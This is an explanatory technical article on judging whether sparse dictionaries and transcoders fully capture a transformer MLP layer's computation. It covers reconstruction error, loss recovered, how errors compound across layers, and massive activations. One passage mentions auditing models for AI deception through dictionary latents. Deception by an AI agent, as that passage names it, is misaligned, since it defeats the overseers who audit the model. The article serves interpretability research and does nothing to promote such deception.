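# Can a sparse dictionary capture everything an MLP layer does? How completeness could be judged

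## What does a sparse dictionary do to an MLP layer, and what would make it complete?

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Sparse dictionary learning describes what an MLP layer does on a given token by rewriting the layer's activity, which may be thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal parts, hope that each entry stands for one thing the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script".

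How much a dictionary's completeness matters depends on its use. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's public release of more than 400 dictionaries, lists preventing deception by autonomous AI agents as one hoped-for application. An auditor who searches a dictionary for entries related to deception and finds none has learned something only if the dictionary leaves out nothing that matters.

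### The layer and its neurons

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Write $x$ for the vector that the MLP layer reads. In its simplest form the layer computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}},$$

and then adds $y$ to the residual stream. The first matrix maps $x$ to a longer vector, ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to the length of $x$. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden activation $a$. The one-layer transformer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) has a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

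Many newer models use a gated layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write its neurons as

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x, \quad u = W_{\text{up}}\,x,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Two linear readings of the same input multiply each other, and a second linear map again carries $a$ to the output. A gated neuron can take negative values, which a ReLU neuron cannot.

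The coordinates of $a$ deserve their own name because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with the coordinates of word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, changes the coordinates but not the model's behavior, so no single embedding coordinate can have special meaning. The same change of coordinates doesn't work for the hidden activations of an MLP layer, because ReLU does not commute with a rotation.

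### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons are special coordinates for the layer, but they need not be meaningful individually. One of the 512 neurons in the Anthropic model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret the layer one neuron at a time.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions. A feature here means a unit that the model represents or computes with, whether or not anyone has found it. The term is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively used the idea of a property to which a sufficiently large model would devote a neuron. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many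 more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each feature one of these directions, reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few tokens, because sparse features seldom coincide and a nonlinearity can remove small amounts of interference.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues found that training can favor a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help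 predict the next token when four mutually exclusive, equally common features each predict a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The case for a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons therefore rests on the hypothesis that the layer stores features in superposition, for which polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence.

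### Three features in two neurons

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Take two neurons that can be negative, as gated neurons can, and three features whose directions are unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is $-\tfrac12$. The layer's activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and applying ReLU reads the features back.

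| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation of the two neurons | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ alone | $(1,\ 0)$ | 1, 0, 0 |
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the raw readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength. Two active features are each recovered at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as with no active features, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

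How often this causes problems depends on sparsity. If each feature is active independently on 1 percent of tokens, two or more are active together on about 3 tokens in 10,000. If each is active on 50 percent, that rises to half of all tokens, which makes the scheme useless.

### The two kinds of dictionary

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from examples. Let $v$ be the vector of activations that it must rebuild. In the form Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder and the decoder are

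$$f(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (v - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat v = W_d\, f(v) + b_d.$$

Each entry of $f(v)$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. Training on a large sample of tokens minimizes

$$\|v - \hat v\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(v).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero on any one token. The columns of $W_d$ have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. Even with this constraint, the penalty encourages weaker activations as well as fewer active latents. Later designs avoid this side effect. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, while the JumpReLU autoencoders of *Gemma Scope* zero every latent below a learned threshold and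 penalize the number of active latents directly.

There are stronger methods than a one-step encoder for finding a sparse combination of known directions. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they worried that such a method could recover features the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as the MLP layer it describes.

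Lieberum and colleagues adopted the word "latent" for what the dictionary learned, to distinguish it from the "features" the model is supposed to have. Older papers blur this distinction. A test of completeness is mostly a test of whether the latents match the features.

A transcoder has the same architecture but a different target. It reads the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

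$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the loss

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

Researchers built transcoders to trace connections through the MLP layer. Suppose one SAE before the layer has a latent for Polish surnames, and another SAE after it has a latent that activates on the same token. An experiment on that token can show that the first latent helped cause the second to activate, but not whether English surnames would have done the same, because the path runs through many neurons whose behavior changes with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons. The direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers is the dot product of the earlier one's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction, a fixed number that can be computed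 from the weights. *Gemma Scope 2*, a later release from Google DeepMind, still includes transcoders that read the vector entering the MLP layer and predict the vector leaving it.

A dictionary can therefore attach to an MLP layer in three places.

| Place | Reads | Rebuilds | Part of the layer it does not describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | $a$ | $a$ | the steps from $x$ to $a$ |
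| Layer output | $y$ | $y$ | all the steps from $x$ to $y$ |
| Input-to-output map | $x$ | $y$ | none, if the approximation is good |

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on the MLP's hidden activations, Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP autoencoders on its output, and a transcoder approximates the map from the layer's input to its output. The choice affects what the error measures. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the second matrix maps 512 numbers to 128, so at least 384 dimensions of variation in the hidden activations have no effect on the output or on anything later in the model. Errors in those dimensions still count against a dictionary trained on the hidden activations, but not against one trained on the output.

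Many published dictionaries are trained on the residual stream instead. They describe the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so applying their results to a single MLP layer requires a separate argument.

### Width, L0 and unexplained variance

Three numbers describe a dictionary in almost every paper. Width is the number of latents, that is, the number of columns of the decoder matrix. The widths that Bricken and colleagues tried for their 512 neurons ran from 512 to 131,072. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Over a sample of $n$ tokens with activations $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

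$$L_0 = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \#\{\,i : f_i(v_j) > 0\,\}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar v$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_{j} \|v_j - \hat v_j\|_2^2}{\sum_{j} \|v_j - \bar v\|_2^2}.$$

For a transcoder, the layer's output $y$ replaces $v$ and the transcoder's prediction replaces $\hat v$. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average output. FVU exceeds 1 when the reconstruction is worse than that guess (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026). Shabalin and Piotrowski measured values above 1 on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, when they kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer and deleted the rest without any correction.

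FVU means little without L0. A dictionary with one latent per ReLU neuron, each copying its neuron, has an FVU of exactly 0 but explains nothing. Its L0 is the number of active neurons.

Even at low L0, a dictionary can miss active features without raising the FVU, as the example of three directions at 120 degrees shows. Suppose a dictionary has exactly the right three latents, and each feature is active independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. The three directions sum to zero, so the average activation is zero and the variance is $3p(1-p)$. Errors arise only when exactly two features are active, which happens with probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and gives a squared error of $\tfrac14$. The FVU is therefore $p/4$, or 0.25 percent for features active on one token in a hundred. When all three features are active, they sum to the zero vector, which the dictionary reconstructs perfectly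 while missing all three, so these tokens add nothing to the FVU.

### Five things "complete" can mean

Bricken and colleagues asked whether their dictionary's features tell the "full story" of the MLP layer, and called this the question they were "least able to answer". They noted that it could mean several things: how much of the layer's contribution to prediction the features account for, how much of the model's behavior people can now understand, or what fraction of the true features the dictionary contains, if a discrete set of true features exists. They reported that the features recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction, which measures completeness in at most the first sense.

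It helps to separate five claims.

1. The dictionary rebuilds the activations, with a low FVU at a low L0.
2. It keeps the layer's effect on predictions, so that the model predicts text as well with the dictionary's output in place of the real activations.
3. It lists every feature the layer represents or computes with.
4. It computes the output in the same way as the layer does, a property known as mechanistic faithfulness.
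5. People can explain what every latent stands for.

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations accurately without preserving the model's predictions, and vice versa. If 1 percent of the output's variance lies along a direction that marks whether a sentence is negated, a dictionary that misses only this direction has an FVU of 0.01 but spoils every prediction that depends on the word "not". If a direction carries 40 percent of the variance but no later layer uses it, dropping it raises the FVU to 0.4 and changes no prediction.

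Something like the second case occurs in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski again kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, but this time trained one linear map to correct the pruned layer's output. The model's predictions were then closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). However, the FVU was still substantially higher than the transcoders'. The comparison is a little unfair to transcoders trained only to reconstruct, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence. It still shows that the two measures can rank the same replacements in opposite orders.

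Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU across the sites they tested, but residual-stream dictionaries damaged predictions more than MLP-output dictionaries did. They conjecture that one MLP layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the input to later layers. If so, an MLP dictionary can do little damage to predictions while getting much of its own layer wrong.

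A dictionary can pass both tests and still not list the layer's features. Suppose a layer has one feature for Welsh and another for government prose, and all the Welsh in the sample comes from government websites. A dictionary with one latent for official Welsh and another for the remaining government prose can reconstruct every activation in the sample and preserve the model's predictions. But it has no latent for Welsh as such, so it would reconstruct the activations for a Welsh poem poorly. A dictionary can also contain exactly the features' directions and still reconstruct activations imperfectly. If the sparsity penalty weakens each active latent to 80 percent of its proper strength, the squared error is 4 percent of the activation's squared length (taking the biases as zero).

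A dictionary can match a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. For example, a layer might add two digits by a general rule, while a transcoder uses 100 latents, one for each pair of digits, that each write the correct answer. Their outputs would agree for every pair, but the transcoder would have replaced the rule with a lookup table, and a researcher who studied only the transcoder would get the wrong account of how the model adds.

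A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's computation without explaining it. If its encoder equals $W_{\text{in}}$, its decoder equals $W_{\text{out}}$, and its biases match the layer's, then its activations, predictions and mechanism are all correct by construction. But one latent still responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, and if the layer uses superposition, the transcoder has fewer latents than the layer has features.

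A dictionary is easier to explain if it leaves out some of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script with particular care. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of their training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is highly active. A dictionary containing only that latent would be almost fully explained, but it would leave out the rest of the layer's work.

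Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their survey, grading claims about a feature on six levels, from statistical presence in the activations up to mechanistic faithfulness. They caution that meeting one level does not imply meeting the next. Their scale grades evidence about features that someone has already proposed, but completeness also concerns the features nobody has proposed. A trained language model has no known list of features to check against, so the fraction found can't be computed the way FVU can, where the denominator is the variance of the activations.

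## How much of the layer's effect on predictions does a dictionary recover?

To measure a dictionary's effect on predictions, researchers replace the MLP layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

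Bricken and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on a one-layer transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then trained dictionaries of many widths on 8 billion samples of the hidden activations of the transformer's 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron, and recovered 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. The widest, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 percent.

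### The formula and its baseline

The percentage, known as loss recovered, compares three losses: $L_{\text{orig}}$ for the intact model, $L_{\text{zero}}$ for the model with the layer's activations set to zero, and $L_{\text{dict}}$ for the model with the dictionary's reconstruction. The layer is worth $L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}$, and the dictionary gives up $L_{\text{dict}} - L_{\text{orig}}$ of that. The share that survives is

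$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{dict}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.00, zeroing the layer raises it to 4.00, and the dictionary gives 3.21. The score is then $1 - 0.21/1.00$, or 79 percent. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than zeroing the layer scores 0. The score can also be negative, if the reconstruction raises the loss more than zeroing the layer does. The extra loss of 0.21 means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls by 19 percent, because $e^{-0.21} \approx 0.81$.

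The score depends heavily on the baseline. Zeroing a layer removes both the part of its output that varies from token to token and the constant part, which the rest of the model was trained with. Setting the activations to their average removes only the variation, so it usually raises the loss less. If it raises the loss to 3.50 in the example, the same dictionary scores $1 - 0.21/0.50$, or 58 percent.

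The zero baseline can give a dictionary credit even when it uses none of its latents. A dictionary with all its latents switched off still outputs its bias, $b_d$. If the bias equals the average activation, the loss is 3.50, so the dictionary recovers 50 percent of the loss against the zero baseline and 0 percent against the mean baseline. FVU already uses the average activation as its reference point, so there is a good case for using it here too.

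The site matters even more than the choice between zero and the mean. Zeroing the residual stream erases the token's embedding and everything earlier layers added, which is much worse than losing one MLP layer. The losses in the table are invented, and the dictionary increases the loss by the same amount in every row.

| Baseline | Loss under the baseline | Loss with the dictionary | Loss recovered |
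|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer set to its mean | 3.50 | 3.21 | 58% |
| MLP layer set to zero | 4.00 | 3.21 | 79% |
| Residual stream set to zero | 13.00 | 3.21 | 98% |

A score of 98 percent on the residual stream may therefore be no better than 79 percent on an MLP layer.

### What the 79 percent leaves out

Bricken and colleagues wanted readers to take their figures "with a significant grain of salt". Their main worry was a long tail of features, in which recovering each further point of loss takes more features than the last. Their two results fit this pattern. The 4,096-latent dictionary has about 52 latents for each percentage point it recovers. The 131,072-latent dictionary recovers 15.5 points more, at about 8,200 extra latents per point.

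Using 32 times as many latents cut the missing share from 21 percent to 5.5 percent, a factor of 3.8. If the same power law continued, cutting it to 1 percent would take about 11 million latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Two points can't establish a power law, so this only illustrates how many latents it could take to recover the last few percent. A weaker sparsity penalty also raises the score by letting more latents be active at once, so loss recovered (like FVU) means little without L0.

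An average is also least informative about the tail. Suppose a dictionary lost the layer's entire contribution on Arabic text, which is 0.13 percent of the training tokens, and kept everything else. If the layer helps about as much on Arabic tokens as on others, the dictionary would still score about 99.9 percent. The average would hide the kind of error that matters to someone auditing a model for a rare behavior.

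A dictionary can also recover loss through latents that people can't interpret. Bricken and colleagues did not think all of their latents were cleanly interpretable, and suspected that some mix unrelated things when weakly active. In one test, a language model used written explanations of latents to predict which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the 79 percent is an upper limit on how much of the layer's contribution people could explain with this dictionary, and the explained share is probably a good deal lower. However, switching off individual latents, such as the one for Arabic script, worsened the predictions it was expected to worsen, which is decent evidence that the dictionary recovers something the model uses.

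The model was an easy case. It has only one layer, so the MLP's output goes almost straight to the prediction, each latent's effect on the scores of the possible next tokens is close to linear, and no later layer can amplify the dictionary's errors. Bricken and colleagues also expected a small model to have fewer features, and warned that the results might not generalize to models with many layers.

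### Latents that never activate

In 2023, it was hard to train a dictionary on an MLP layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and reported "mixed success" with MLP layers. Many latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on any text in the corpus. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer has neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret automatically. That leaves fewer working latents than neurons, so the dictionary has no chance of listing features in superposition. In the early layers, however, a large fraction of latents were active.

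Cunningham and colleagues' dead latents came partly from their design. They used the same matrix, transposed, for the encoder and the decoder, and found that separate matrices left fewer dead latents in MLP layers. They also trained on at most 50 million activation vectors, compared with Bricken and colleagues' 8 billion. Bricken and colleagues also had dead latents, which they periodically reset to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 on fewer than one in a million, so the 79 percent score effectively comes from about 3,600 latents.

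Later training methods mostly solved the problem of dead latents, at least on the residual stream. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. The researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, let the two diverge during training, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With these changes, only 7 percent of the 16 million latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

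A dictionary with live latents can still fail to preserve the model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues' residual-stream dictionaries trained more reliably than their MLP dictionaries, but replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction still raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.47.

### Converting lost performance into training compute

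An increase of 0.47 is hard to judge by itself, and the percentage recovered depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues suggested measuring how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the degraded one. Loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows, so a researcher can estimate that compute from the degraded model's loss.

Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.10 near the end of training. A dictionary that adds 0.21 to the loss cancels the gain from 2.1 doublings, so the model performs like one trained with $2^{-2.1}$, or about 23 percent, of the compute. If each doubling lowers the loss by only 0.05, the same increase leaves it at about 5 percent. Because returns to compute diminish, a given increase in loss cancels a larger share of the training compute in a larger model.

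Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent dictionary. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same substitution scored 98.2 percent on a scale where zeroing the residual stream scores 0 and leaving it unchanged scores 100. That score is high mainly because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much.

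Lieberum and colleagues found that errors of the same relative size do more damage in the residual stream than in an MLP layer, so the 10 percent figure does not apply to an MLP layer. The two models can also differ even when their loss is equal. GPT-4 with a dictionary inserted might keep obscure facts that a smaller model never learned, and lose routine skills that the smaller model has.

The added loss is related to reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries that differed only in width, with L0 fixed, and found a clean power law between squared error and added loss. The power law no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. The relationship can also fail between different kinds of replacement, as it did for Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons.

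### Replacing one MLP layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used a similar measure for a single MLP layer. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They then replaced the layer with the transcoder and compared the model's loss with that of checkpoints Pythia's developers had released from earlier in training. The loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on only 25 percent of the data, which for a model of fixed size also means 25 percent of the compute.

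The transcoder's 25 percent is higher than GPT-4's 10 percent, but errors in a single MLP layer's output can do much less damage. Setting the layer's output to zero left the model roughly level with a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data, as did driving the latents with activations predicted from written explanations. The useful scale for this layer therefore starts at about 10 or 15 percent, and 25 is near the bottom of it. If each doubling of the data reduced loss by the same amount, the transcoder would have recovered between a quarter and two fifths of the layer's contribution. The real figure is probably higher, since early doublings usually help more than late ones, but either estimate is very rough because the checkpoints' losses on these prompts do not fall steadily with training.

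Paulo and Belrose also gave the transcoder a skip connection, a linear map that runs directly from the layer's input to its output alongside the latents. They found that it improved the approximation without making the latents less interpretable. But the latents don't capture whatever part of the layer's effect passes through that map, so they account for even less of the effect than the replacement's loss suggests.

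They did not try to replace every MLP layer, because they expected that this would probably make the model unusable.

### How errors compound across layers

Their pessimism has a simple basis. When a transcoder replaces one layer, it reads the same input as the original layer did. When transcoders replace all of them, each one after the first reads a residual stream that the earlier ones have already disturbed. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the altered and the original residual stream on entry to layer $\ell$, and let $e_\ell$ be the error that the transcoder would make there even on the correct input. Leaving attention aside, and for small differences,

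$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\delta_\ell + e_\ell,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_\ell$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix saying how each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. The old error passes through the residual connection, the transcoder's response to it comes on top, and then the new error.

Suppose every layer adds a new error of size 1 and multiplies the existing error by $g$. If all the errors point the same way, the total after $n$ layers is $(g^n - 1)/(g - 1)$. For 12 layers, this is about 21 when $g$ is 1.1 and about 7 when $g$ is 0.9. When $g$ is 1, the total is 12, but it falls to about 3.5 if the errors are perpendicular. Whether a stack of good transcoders makes a good model therefore depends on how the errors line up and how the layers respond to them, which FVU doesn't measure.

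In real models, attention also carries errors to other token positions, and a disturbed residual stream changes the attention patterns themselves. Transcoders usually train on the original model's activations, so when transcoders replace every MLP layer, they receive inputs unlike any they trained on. In a TopK transcoder, a small error in the input can change which latents are in the top k and stay active.

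It therefore matters which test a percentage comes from. A researcher can replace one layer at a time, replace all the layers but feed each transcoder the original model's activations, or replace all of them and let errors from earlier layers affect later ones. The dictionaries have to work together only in the last case. Some researchers train transcoders for this case by penalizing changes in the model's final output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared several methods on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found that dictionaries trained this way were more sensitive to a mismatch between training and test procedures than their own method, which splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. A dictionary that scores well under the procedure it was trained with may score worse under another.

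### Replacing many MLP layers at once

The most encouraging result comes from vision. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each of the 12 MLP layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoders' average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.078. Replacing all 12 layers with them lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the abstract concept an icon depicts, such as "angry", only from 74.3 to 72.9 percent.

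The 1.4-point drop in accuracy understates how much the predictions changed. The altered model's top answer agreed with the original's on 90.2 percent of images, so almost one answer in ten changed. Many of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or corrected errors while others introduced them. The transcoders' L0 is also high. Each keeps 1,024 latents active on every token, but the layer's output has only 768 dimensions. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce any vector in that space exactly, if nothing restricts their strengths. Gao and colleagues pointed out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, and these transcoders exceed that number. Their encoders still have to predict the right strengths from the layer's input, so the result is some evidence that a sparse description suffices,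 but it is weak.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) had less success with a vision transformer of the same design. Accuracy stayed near the original when transcoders replaced only the late MLP layers, but dropped when they replaced all MLP layers at all token positions. The study attributes the drop to the difficulty of reproducing how the early layers process individual image patches. Errors in the early layers also pass through the most later layers before reaching the output.

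Errors can grow even more in image generators, because the same network runs several times on its own output. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps. They replaced 32 MLP layers at once, one for image tokens and one for text tokens in each of the first 16 blocks, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged. The FVU was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image layers and no higher than 0.011 for the text layers. Over 512 prompts, the final output (before decoding into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original model's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

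In a control experiment from the same study, Mazur and colleagues isolated the compounding by adding each transcoder's error back in, so that only rounding differences remained. When they did this at the last of the four steps, the output matched the original almost perfectly. When they did it at the first step, the similarity fell to 0.985 after the three ordinary steps that followed. If rounding errors grow that much, it is not surprising that an FVU of 0.30 noticeably changes the output.

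Results for language models are worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a test with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary in which each latent can write to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. When its reconstructions replaced all the MLP layers, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50 percent of prompts from the Pile. A loss of that size can arise even if the replacement for each layer is fairly accurate. If each of 12 replacements independently changed the top prediction on 5 percent of prompts, the original prediction would remain on only $0.95^{12}$, or 54 percent, of prompts.

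Researchers who use such dictionaries to trace how a model reached an answer usually avoid the problem by freezing the attention patterns from the original run and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the dictionary missed. The altered model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence that a dictionary is complete, because any dictionary would produce it. Even with an empty one, the corrections would contain the layers' entire output.

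## What is in the variance a dictionary leaves unexplained?

The corrections that make an altered model match the original on a prompt are the dictionary's reconstruction errors. How incomplete the dictionary is depends on what those errors contain, but FVU measures only their size. An FVU of 0.1 could mean that the dictionary lacks some of the layer's features, or that it has all of them and the rest of the activation is noise. It could also mean that the dictionary reconstructs one very large signal and gets much of the rest wrong.

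### One direction can hide the rest

Squared error adds up across perpendicular directions. This makes FVU an average over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each one. Take any direction $p$ of length 1, and let $e = v - \hat v$ be the error on a token. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\|e\|_2^2 = (p\cdot e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|_2^2,$$

where $e_\perp$ is the part of the error perpendicular to $p$. The activation's deviation from the average, $v - \bar v$, splits in the same way. Let $w$ be the share of the total variance that lies along $p$. Summing over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

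$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_p + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_\perp.$$

Here $\mathrm{FVU}_p$ compares error with variance along $p$ only, and $\mathrm{FVU}_\perp$ compares them in all the other directions together. If the dictionary rebuilds the activation almost exactly along $p$, the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\perp \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}.$$

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this split to dictionaries for the residual stream in the middle of nine language models. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and kept 64 of them active on each token. For $p$ they used the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. In GPT-2 this direction accounts for about 97 percent of the variance, so a total FVU of 0.4 percent implies an FVU of 0.4/0.03,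 or about 13 percent, in the remaining directions. Unrounded numbers give 14 percent, which matches what Delisle and Tan measured.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU in the other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
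| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96 percent of the total variance but leaves 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can also rank dictionaries in the wrong order. The Gemma dictionary has a total FVU 180 times that of the Qwen one, but explains clearly more of the variance outside the dominant direction.

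The dictionaries still explain much of the variance in those other directions. In GPT-2, a dictionary with 64 active latents leaves 14 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for a reconstruction from the next 64 principal components.

### Massive activations

The imbalance comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Early MLP layers write these values, which turn those tokens into attention sinks. Other tokens attend to the sinks largely regardless of what the text is about.

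A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, spread over many directions, and one token in a hundred lies 57 units away from them along a single direction. The outliers add a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 57^2 \approx 32$, or 97 percent of the total. In some models almost all the outliers are at the start of the text. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

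The model depends on the dominant direction, but that direction may contain very little information about the text. Fixing its strength at the overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Llama's from 2.60 to 4.61. Fixing it at the average for each token position left both losses almost unchanged, so in these two models a table of averages by position can replace the direction that supplies 97 percent of the variance. In Qwen, the loss still rose from 2.58 to 4.44 with the positional averages.

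Massive activations also use up the dictionary's latents. On tokens with them, about 63 of the 64 active latents overlapped with the dominant direction in three of the models. These latents differ from one training run to the next.

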